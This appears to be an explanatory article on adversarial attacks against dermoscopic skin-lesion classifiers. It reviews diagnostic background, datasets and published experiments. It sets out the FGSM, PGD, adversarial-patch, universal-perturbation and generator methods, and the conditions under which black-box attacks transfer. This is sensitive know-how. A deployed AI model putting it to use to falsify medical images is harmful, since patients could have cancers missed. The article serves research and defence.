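# Adversarial attacks on skin-lesion classifiers and the risk of manipulated diagnoses

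## Skin-lesion classifiers and adversarial images

A skin-lesion classifier is a trained computer model that outputs a diagnosis or a probability of cancer from an image of a mole or other mark on the skin. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the classifier's input to make its output wrong, so that a melanoma is labeled harmless or a harmless mole is labeled melanoma. The attacker may edit the image file, or alter the skin or the camera before the picture is taken. Some of these changes are too small for a person to see. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that a melanoma classifier was vulnerable to such attacks, and other researchers have since tried them on phone apps and general-purpose AI models.

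### What a dermatologist looks for

Melanoma is the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. Melanomas and nevi, which are ordinary benign moles, both grow from melanocytes, the cells that make pigment. Simple surgery can cure an early melanoma, but it may look much like a nevus. In *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the diagnosis as a balance between missing an early melanoma and cutting out too many benign nevi. A doctor in doubt removes the lesion, and a pathologist diagnoses it under the microscope.

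The visible warning signs of melanoma are asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. Each sign is weak by itself. In *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, a prospective series of 481 lesions from Brazil, 46.3% of the melanomas were asymmetrical, but so were 43.9% of the other lesions. More than one colour appeared in 39.8% of the melanomas and 37.2% of the other lesions. Lesions this small are a hard test because the size limit excludes one of the usual signs, a large diameter.

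Dermoscopy is the inspection or photography of skin through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reduces surface reflection. It shows structures in the upper layers of the skin that the unaided eye cannot see: a brown mesh called the pigment network, dots, globules (nests of melanocytes), streaks, and white or blue-grey areas. According to *Assessment of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermoscopy and High Frequency Ultrasound Examination*, the dots and globules of a nevus are uniform in size, colour and shape and symmetrically arranged, while those of a melanoma vary and usually sit towards the edge. The pigment network also changes in melanoma, and *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network as one with uneven colour, line thickness and spacing.

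Dermatologists either recognise a lesion's overall pattern or score its features with a method such as the ABCD rule or the seven-point checklist. They need to consider several features together because a structure that strongly suggests melanoma may be rare even among melanomas. In the Brazilian series, a blue-white veil was absent from 98.9% of non-melanoma lesions, but only 3.2% of melanomas had one.

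Dermoscopy and experience both help doctors detect melanoma. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites clinical studies in which doctors caught 82.6% of melanomas when they added dermoscopy to the visual examination, compared with 70.5% without it. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy caught 85.7% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81.3% of other lesions. Primary care physicians caught only 49.5% of melanomas, though they correctly ruled it out in 91.3% of other lesions. A classifier that could help them detect melanoma as well as specialists do would be useful.

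All these signs concern shape, colour and arrangement over areas large enough to see, and no checklist depends on the exact value of a single pixel.

### Image collections and training

The first programs for this task copied the checklists by measuring asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter, then combining the measurements in a simple classifier. Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, note that changes in lighting, hairs across the lesion and differences between cameras easily disrupt such systems. Deep neural networks replaced the hand-coded measurements with features learned from labelled images.

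Many of the labelled images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), an effort to improve melanoma diagnosis. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images. *IMA++* (2025) reports over 1.2 million images of all kinds in the archive, including more than 120,000 publicly available dermoscopic images.

HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images", is a well-known collection of skin-lesion images. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes its 10,015 dermoscopic images, gathered over 20 years at the Medical University of Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The images are divided into seven classes: 6,705 show nevi, 1,113 melanomas, 1,099 benign keratoses, 514 basal cell carcinomas, 327 actinic keratoses or Bowen's disease, 142 vascular lesions and 115 dermatofibromas.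 Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images. The other diagnoses were based on the lesion staying unchanged during follow-up, agreement between two experts, or microscopy of the living skin.

Tschandl and colleagues removed out-of-focus and badly magnified images from HAM10000, so the collection is cleaner than the photographs patients would take with their phones. It also contains several photographs of some lesions, taken at different magnifications or angles. If one photograph of a lesion is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test overstates how well the model performs on new lesions.

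Finlayson and colleagues trained their melanoma classifier in a standard way. They took ResNet-50, a network already trained on ImageNet's large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ISIC images of benign and malignant melanocytic lesions. They used about 85% of the images for training and 15% for testing, and rotated, flipped and blended the training images to add variety.

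A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind to produce a single score. A final formula converts the score into a probability of melanoma between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function measures how far that probability is from the correct label. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly, in small steps, and repeats the process over thousands of images.

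### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when cancers are rare. A program that answered "not melanoma" to every image in HAM10000 would be right 88.9% of the time but miss every melanoma. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that it classifies as benign. When melanoma is the only target, every other lesion counts as a negative.

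Pham and colleagues describe PROVE-AI, a prospective study in which an open-source algorithm assessed 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%.

| | Flagged as melanoma | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Not melanoma | 318 | 190 | 508 |

Sensitivity is 92 divided by 95, and specificity is 190 divided by 508. The classifier missed three melanomas but produced 318 false alarms.

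The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, the probability above which the program flags a lesion. The PROVE-AI investigators had fixed theirs in advance to aim for 95% sensitivity. A higher threshold would have cleared more benign lesions but missed more cancers. Researchers can assess a classifier without choosing a single threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value of 0 means that every melanoma scores below every benign lesion, which hardly ever happens by accident but can happen under attack.

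On unaltered images, classifiers now perform about as well as dermatologists. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis of prospective studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, with specificities of 75.6% and 75.3%. But accuracy can fall on unfamiliar images even when nobody has tampered with them. Pham and colleagues report that the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC challenge dropped from 82.0% to 58.8% in balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates across the diagnoses) on a test set closer to the variety seen in clinical practice.

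### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. The difference between the original and the altered image is the perturbation, and the largest change the attacker allows to any single pixel value is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Surprisingly, a change of a few grey levels can affect the output of a program trained to recognise melanoma. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such small changes matter, using only multiplication and addition.

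Consider the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b a constant. The probability of malignancy is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel value by at most ε. To lower it as much as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every pixel value whose weight is positive and adds ε to every one whose weight is negative. If the average weight, ignoring signs, is m, the score falls by ε × m × n. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

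The following numbers are invented for illustration. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The score then falls by 0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 3.0. If the original image scored 1.99, the malignancy probability drops from 88% to 27%. Doubling ε to 0.04 would take it below 2%, so even a clinic that uses a low threshold would not flag the image.

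If the attacker still changes every pixel value by 0.02 but chooses each direction by coin toss, some changes raise the score, others lower it, and they nearly cancel. When all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.008, and the probability stays at 88%. The two altered images would look equally clean or equally grainy to a person, yet the aligned change moves the score almost 400 times as far. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail against an attack of the same strength.

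Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of those altered with an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale.

The argument is less secure for deep networks, which are not linear overall. Many of them divide the space of possible images into regions and follow a linear formula within each one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be fooled in the same way. If this fully explained the failures, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that the formula changes more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier and shows how many small aligned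 changes can add up. It does not fully explain why deep networks fail, although attacks based on it do work on them.

### Computing the perturbation

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker uses the same machinery and asks for the gradient with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, would a slight increase make the error larger or smaller? Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

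x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one number per pixel value. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, or to 0 where the gradient is zero. Multiplying the result by ε gives a change of the full permitted size, and adding that change to x gives the adversarial image. The method takes a single step, which is the best attack on the linear classifier above because the gradient there is the same for every image, up to a scaling factor.

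In a deep network the slope changes as the image moves, so a single long step may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and looks at the slope afresh before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. One step reads:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

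The attacker starts with the original image or a random point within ε of it. At each step t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵗ and changes each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then limits each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The image after a set number of steps is the adversarial example.

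PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than the one-step method. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a network they had trained to resist attack, using small photographs of everyday objects. The one-step method cut accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD cut it to 45.8%. The team also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that it nearly always reached about the same loss. They conjectured from this that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture is unproven and doesn't cover attacks that exceed the ε limit.

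A larger ε in one paper than in another does not by itself mean a stronger attack, because papers use different pixel scales. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 for handwritten digits and an ε of 8 for colour photographs. The 8 is on a scale of 0 to 255 and equals about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, a tenth of the ε for the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 in their most famous example. This was one grey level after the network's rescaling, but would be nearly two on the 0–1 scale. Finlayson and colleagues give an ε of 0.02 for their medical images but do not state the pixel scale. That is about 5 grey levels if values run from 0 to 1, and half as many if they run from −1 to 1.

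### What the attacker can reach

Both methods require the gradient, which cannot be computed without the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. An insider could carry out such an attack, as could anyone if the developer has published the model. White-box attacks also serve as a worst case for testing.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Some black-box attackers send the model many images and learn from its outputs. Others prepare the attack without querying the target. They train their own model, called a surrogate, use PGD to compute adversarial examples against it, and then submit those examples to the target. The attack transfers if the target makes the same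 mistake as the surrogate. This can happen because models that have learned the same task from similar data tend to share weaknesses.

A black-box attack works better the more closely the surrogate matches the target. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' attack-resistant network to 50.0% with white-box access and to 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy. When the examples came from a copy trained without attack resistance, accuracy was 86.0%, only slightly below normal. In the black-box tests of Finlayson and colleagues, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, an assumption that favors the attacker. They justify it by noting that most published medical image models start from one of a few well-known networks. Attackers can also get training images from public collections such as HAM10000. An unusual network that a company trained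 on private images would be harder to imitate, though an attack on it would also be called "black-box".

Attacks can also be targeted, meant to produce one particular wrong answer, or untargeted, meant to produce any wrong answer. The distinction disappears when the only possible outputs are melanoma and benign, but it matters a good deal with the seven classes of HAM10000. For example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model classifies a nevus as a benign keratosis, an error that would seldom harm the patient. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors count as successes. Some attackers compute a separate perturbation for each image, while others use a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads the model on most images.

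Finally, attacks differ in when they occur. A digital attack changes the file after the camera records it, so the attacker needs access somewhere between the camera and the classifier. A physical attack changes the skin, the lens or the scene before the exposure. It requires no computer access, and checking that the file is unchanged since capture will not reveal it, but it must work despite changes in angle, focus and light. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is easier in medicine than in, say, road traffic, because clinics take images in standard positions and under standard lighting. The budget ε is of little use for describing a physical attack, because a sticker or pen mark may completely change a few hundred pixels while leaving the rest untouched, and a person looking at the image can often see it.

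## The 2018 experiment on melanoma, eye and chest images

Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers that they had built for research, not products that clinics used. One detected melanoma in dermoscopic images, one detected diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, and one detected pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) on chest X-rays. The team chose these tasks because public images were available and each task was a well-known success of deep learning in medicine.

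### Three classifiers and two attacks

The team built the eye and chest classifiers, like the melanoma classifier, by fine-tuning ResNet-50. For the eye model, they merged the training and test images from a public competition and labeled each image by whether it showed retinopathy of grade 2 or worse, the level at which a patient needs a referral. For the chest model, they used only X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" or "no finding".

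The team tuned the models very little. On the project's code page, *adversarial medicine*, they report nearly identical results with Inception, another standard network. They also warn of "some big problems in these datasets", without saying what they are, and recommend the models only as a proof of concept. Because of these problems, accuracy on clean images may not predict performance in a clinic. The problems matter less for the attacks, which require only a model that classifies its own test images well.

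The first attack was PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02, in white-box and black-box versions. It produced a perturbation too faint for a person to notice, computed separately for each test image.

The second attack used an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that replaces part of the image. The team pasted the patches at random angles with a scale of 0.4. If that scale is the ratio of the patch's width to the image's width, a square patch covers 16% of the picture, enough to hide a good part of a mole.

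A patch that size could mislead a classifier simply by covering the lesion, so as a control the team pasted in natural images of the same size, again at random angles. To make the control as strong as possible, they used the images to which the model gave the highest probability of the wrong diagnosis. For example, they would paste a small image that the model confidently classified as melanoma onto a photograph of a nevus.

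### Results on the dermoscopic images

| Input to the melanoma classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 37.9% |
| Natural-image patches (control) | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patches, white-box | 0% |
| Adversarial patches, black-box | 1.37% |

White-box PGD made the classifier mislabel every test image. The AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.000, an almost complete reversal of the ranking. Black-box PGD reduced the number of correct answers by 57%.

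The classifier's confidence (the probability it gives to the answer it picks) stayed high under attack, averaging 100% under white-box PGD and 92.0% under black-box PGD, compared with 94.1% on clean images. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught few of these errors.

The natural patches reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the adversarial patches eliminated nearly all of it, so covering the lesion doesn't explain the result. The control may even overstate the effect of an ordinary patch, because "malignant" is a reasonable classification for a nevus photograph with a melanoma pasted into it.

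The 0% accuracy under patches also implies that the team used at least two patches. If a single patch pushed every image towards "malignant", the model would still classify the melanomas correctly, so the attacker needs one patch for the benign images and another for the melanomas.

### Why one patch works on many images

The method comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, who developed it on everyday photographs. They looked for the patch p̂ that satisfies:

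p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here x is an image, l a location in it and t a transformation such as rotation or resizing. A applies t to the patch p and pastes the result into x at l. P(ŷ | …) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer, ŷ, for the patched image. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, and arg max selects the patch with the highest average.

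The attacker starts with an arbitrary patch and pastes it into a batch of training images at random places, angles and sizes. The gradient shows how to change each pixel of the patch to raise the average log-probability of ŷ. The attacker adjusts the patch, draws a new batch and repeats. Outside the area under the patch, the photographs don't change.

Averaging over random draws makes the patch work on images that were not used to create it. A pattern that works only on one particular mole or in one corner helps in few of the draws, so it adds little to the average. The averaging therefore favours a pattern that raises the probability of ŷ against almost any background. A classifier generalises to new images for the same reason, and in both cases the new images must resemble those in training. Finlayson and colleagues fitted their patches on the whole training set and tested them on images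 from the same archive. The patch's position matters little, partly because ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image.

A patch is also powerful because ε does not apply inside it. In the invented linear classifier used earlier, with 150,528 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.001, changing every value by 0.02 moved the score by 3.0. A patch covering 16% of the image controls about 24,000 values. If those values started at mid-grey, the attacker can change each by 0.5 and move the score by about 12.

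Brown and colleagues suggest another reason. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to report the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Their network labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the patch on the table, printed as a sticker, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster was far less effective. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that networks rely too heavily on salient local features. This explanation fits photographs of tables better than dermoscopic images, which usually show a single lesion, and the medical experiment did not test it.

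Black-box patches were harder to make for everyday photographs. Brown and colleagues fitted a patch on four networks together and tested it on a fifth, where it had to be considerably larger than a white-box patch to work reliably. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) also fitted patches on several models to mislead other models. Finlayson and colleagues had an easier problem, with only two possible answers and a surrogate of the same design as the victim. This may be why their black-box patches did almost as well as their white-box ones.

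### How close the surrogate was to the victim

The black-box attacks did not use the victim model's weights or predictions, but the surrogate model had the same architecture as the victim. In an earlier version of their paper, Finlayson and colleagues called this setup slightly "gray" and defended it by arguing that developers publish the design of medical systems so that others can vet them.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, note that earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical models, including this one, also assumed that the attacker and victim had trained on the same data and used the same type of initialization for both models. Finlayson and colleagues initialized theirs with ImageNet weights.

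Bortsova and colleagues varied each similarity between the surrogate and victim models separately to find out how much it helps the attacker. They used eye photographs and chest X-rays from the same public collections, and added microscope images of lymph nodes, in which the models had to detect breast cancer that had spread. They did not test skin images. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. They also split the patients in each training collection in half, so that a surrogate could learn from different patients than the victim. The attacker could not query the victim.

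The researchers tried six values of ε and chose 0.02, the largest at which the change still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The pixel scale ran from −1 to 1, so this is about 2.5 grey levels. The paper's first authors judged subtlety by comparing images side by side, and they could already see a faint change on the X-rays. The table gives the victim model's AUROC, averaged over the two architectures and over the one-step method and PGD.

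| Victim and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet start, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet start for both, same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet start for both, different architectures, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start for both, same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
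| Random start for both, same architecture, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The second row matches the conditions of the 2018 experiment, and the attack on eye images worked far better there than under the other conditions. When both models started from random weights, the AUROC fell only to 0.44, a little worse than guessing. When only the victim started from ImageNet weights, it stayed at 0.80. Training the surrogate on different patients also weakened the attack, even though the two halves of the data were the same size and came from the same collection.

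Ordinary damage to the image does not explain these losses. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the size of the change but destroys its pattern. On eye images with an ε of 0.02, PGD perturbations computed on a surrogate model reduced the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.56, while the shuffled versions left it at 0.85.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems with private training data are less exposed to outside attackers, but one of their results weakens this conclusion. To imitate a developer with a small private collection, they trained eye models on only about 3,900 images, then attacked them using surrogate models trained on about 39,000 images of other patients. When both models were pre-trained on ImageNet and had the same architecture, the target model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. With random initialization, it fell only from 0.61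 to 0.60, but a model that scores 0.61 on clean images is of little use.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to avoid standard architectures, ImageNet weights and public data where possible, and to disclose less about the design. The difficulty is that starting from ImageNet weights made attacks transfer best on eye images, where it also improved the model most. On lymph-node images it did not improve the model, and in the main experiment it made transfer weaker. They recommend unusual components only as an addition to explicit defences, and only if performance does not suffer much. They want developers to keep publishing how they evaluate their systems.

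### Why the melanoma model kept more correct answers

Black-box PGD reduced the melanoma classifier's accuracy to 37.9% and the eye classifier's to almost zero. Finlayson and colleagues do not explain this difference, which comes partly from the choice of measure.

| Task | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, black-box PGD | AUROC, clean | AUROC, black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0.910 | 0.002 |
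| Pneumothorax | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0.937 | 0.014 |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0.858 | 0.071 |

The three models look much more alike when compared by AUROC. After the attack, the melanoma model scored a melanoma above a benign lesion in only 7.1% of pairs, so its ranking was almost reversed, like those of the other two models. It still classified a third of the images correctly because many scores had moved in the wrong direction without crossing the threshold.

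The accuracy and AUROC together imply that the attacked model either missed at least four in five melanomas or raised a false alarm on at least four in five benign lesions. Any melanoma the model flagged must have scored higher than any benign lesion it cleared, so each such pair was ranked correctly. These pairs make up a share of all melanoma-benign pairs equal to sensitivity times specificity. The AUROC is the share of all pairs ranked correctly, so that product was at most 0.071. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so at least one of them was 37.9% or higher, and the other was therefore at most about 19%. Which rate was the low one makes a large difference to a patient, but it cannot be determined from the published figures.

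Some of the gap remains even when measured by AUROC, and the results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest a reason. In their experiments with models pretrained on ImageNet, attacks transferred best on eye images, followed by chest X-rays and then lymph nodes, the same order in which pretraining had improved accuracy. They think models that benefit more from pretraining stay more similar because they keep more of what they learned from ImageNet. If pretraining helps less with dermoscopic images than with eye images, attacks on dermoscopic models should transfer less well. Finlayson and colleagues trained no skin model from random weights, so their data cannot confirm this.

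The amount of training data may also matter. The eye collection has 88,702 images, while the ISIC archive held fewer than 14,000 dermoscopic images in early 2018. Two networks trained on a small, varied collection might end up less alike than two trained on a large, uniform one. Bortsova and colleagues found that halving the surrogate's training set weakened attacks on the eye and chest models, though those surrogates were also trained on different patients from the victim model.

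The choice of ε could also have contributed. Finlayson and colleagues used 0.02 for all three tasks, and Bortsova and colleagues criticise them for not tuning it. A larger value might have pushed more melanoma scores across the threshold while keeping the changes hard to see. Chance could also have affected the result, since the code page provides only one surrogate for each task, and another training run might have produced one that resembled the victim more or less closely. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train several pairs of skin models and vary the starting weights, the data and ε one at a time.

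### From the experiment to *Science*

In March 2019, three of the four original authors published a policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), with two co-authors from Harvard Law School and one from the MIT Media Lab. The article illustrated the problem with one mole, which the classifier classified as benign with more than 99% confidence before the attack and as malignant with 100% confidence after it. Most of the article discusses who might profit from such a change, with insurance fraud as the leading example, and what hospitals could do about it, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept and wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

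Xu, Zhang and colleagues soon reached a similar result with a different melanoma model in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021). The model had an attention module, a component that gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others. They found the model unreliable under attack, along with an eye model and a chest model. The melanoma model's developers had put its trained weights online, so anyone could have mounted a white-box attack on it.

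The 2018 percentages do not show how vulnerable present-day classifiers are, because developers have moved on from ResNet-50 to newer designs such as ConvNeXt. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, a later benchmark study, treats it as an open question whether any of these designs resists attack better than the others.

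## One perturbation for every image, and attacks that only query the model

PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, so an attacker targeting a clinic would have to run it on every patient's photograph. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every image. Malicious software on the clinic's computer would only need to add the same numbers to each file, or an attacker could print the pattern on a sticker for the camera lens. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed such patterns for classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

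### Finding the pattern

The attacker looks for a pattern δ that meets two conditions:

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for most images x

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ξ

C(x) is the diagnosis the classifier gives to image x, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the pattern, and ξ is the largest size allowed. Hirano and colleagues measured size in two ways. With p = ∞, ξ is the same as the perturbation budget ε. With p = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels more if others change less. For an attack aimed at one diagnosis y, the first condition becomes C(x + δ) = y for most images x.

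In a linear classifier, a pattern that lowers one image's score lowers every other image's score by the same amount. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, so the attacker has to find a pattern that works on many images.

The algorithm starts with δ = 0. It picks a training image at random and uses the fast gradient sign method to compute a small change that pushes the image towards a wrong answer, or towards y. It adds the change to δ and, if δ exceeds ξ, shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats this with other images for a set number of iterations. Changes that help with only one image tend to cancel out, while those that help with many images add up. An earlier version of the algorithm, made for everyday photographs, used a slower method at each step and could not target a chosen diagnosis.

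The team started seven network architectures from ImageNet weights, fine-tuned each on 7,000 dermoscopic images from the seven classes of HAM10000, and tested it on another 3,015. On average, the models classified 87.3% of the clean test images correctly.

Hirano and colleagues set ξ to 4% of the average size of an image for untargeted attacks on skin images and 2% for targeted ones. These limits are about 9.5 and 4.7 grey levels out of 255 with p = ∞, or about 6.6 and 3.3 grey levels per pixel value with p = 2 if the pattern is spread evenly over the image. The untargeted limit of 9.5 is roughly two to four times what Finlayson and colleagues allowed, depending on which pixel scale they used, so a reusable pattern seems to require a larger change. Hirano and colleagues describe the altered images as almost imperceptibly different from the originals but report no test with human observers.

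### Fooling rates and the errors behind them

The team measured untargeted attacks by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted diagnosis changes when the attacker adds the pattern. An image counts even if the pattern corrects a wrong prediction. For targeted attacks, they used the share of all test images that the model assigned to the target class. The table gives their results on skin lesions for p = 2, with results for random patterns of the same size in brackets.

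| Architecture | Diagnosis changed (ξ = 4%) | Classified as melanoma (ξ = 2%) | Classified as nevus (ξ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 94.4% (12.2%) | 93.3% (65.6%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 40.4% (8.3%) | 89.6% (71.7%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 64.6% (8.7%) | 91.6% (72.1%) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 92.4% (11.8%) | 97.9% (66.5%) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 97.3% (16.1%) | 92.4% (61.0%) |
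| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 90.5% (13.4%) | 92.1% (65.2%) |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 92.9% (12.2%) | 92.9% (65.8%) |

With p = ∞, the untargeted fooling rates were slightly lower, between 82.9% and 90.3%. The two VGG networks, which have fewer layers than the others, were the hardest to fool when the attacker aimed at melanoma. Hirano and colleagues doubt that switching to them would help much, because the attacks still worked and simpler networks may diagnose less accurately.

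The untargeted pattern had a fooling rate of 92.2%, but Inception V3 classified only 42% of the melanomas as benign, 31% as dermatofibroma and 11% as benign keratosis. It still classified 14% as melanoma. Another 41% moved to the class of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, an early cancer confined to the outer layer of the skin, and 3% moved to basal cell carcinoma. A doctor would want to follow up all three of these diagnoses. Among the nevi, 59% were classified as dermatofibromas, a harmless error, and 31% moved to one of the three classes that call for treatment.

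Hirano and colleagues attribute this preference for dermatofibroma and Bowen's disease to the unequal class sizes. The algorithm is designed to change as many diagnoses as possible. Nevi make up two thirds of the test images, so getting the network to label every image a nevus could change only about a third of the diagnoses. Getting it to label every image a dermatofibroma could change nearly all of them, because dermatofibromas make up only 1.3% of the images. The favoured class also depended on the network, and VGG16 classified most lesions as benign keratoses.

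An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of harm would therefore target one diagnosis. When the target was melanoma, Inception V3 classified 94% of the nevi as melanoma. When the target was nevus, the overall rate of 93.3% overstates the effect, because the model classified 65.6% of the images as nevi even under a random pattern. The relevant figure for missed cancers is the 77% of melanomas that the model classified as nevi, while it still classified 21% correctly. The attack used a change of only about 3 grey levels per pixel value.

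On the chest X-rays, one fixed pattern made the two-class Inception V3 model label 80% of the normal images as pneumonia and 84% of the pneumonia images as normal. The pattern therefore did more than shift every score in the same direction, which is all it could do to a linear classifier. The VGG networks behaved more like a linear classifier, putting most X-rays in a single class, and their fooling rate stayed near 50%.

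### A generator that turned every lesion into a nevus

Allyn, Allou and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems*, targeted only the diagnosis "nevus" and used a different method, training a second neural network, a generator, to take in a dermoscopic image and output a perturbation for it. The perturbation differs for each image, but the attacker doesn't have to search again each time because all the searching happens during the generator's training.

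The team attacked a DenseNet-201 that they had fine-tuned on 8,012 images from HAM10000. They trained the generator for 200 steps to make this model classify every image as a nevus while keeping each altered image close to its original. They tested both on the other 2,003 images.

| | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Melanomas recognised | 58% | 0% |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 73% | 0% |
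| Nevi recognised | 94% | 100% |

The model called every altered image a nevus, so all its errors were in the dangerous direction, toward a benign diagnosis. Accuracy fell by only 17 percentage points because two thirds of the lesions were nevi. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see a moderate decline, even though the classifier could no longer detect any cancer. The decline would be even smaller in a clinic with a larger share of nevi.

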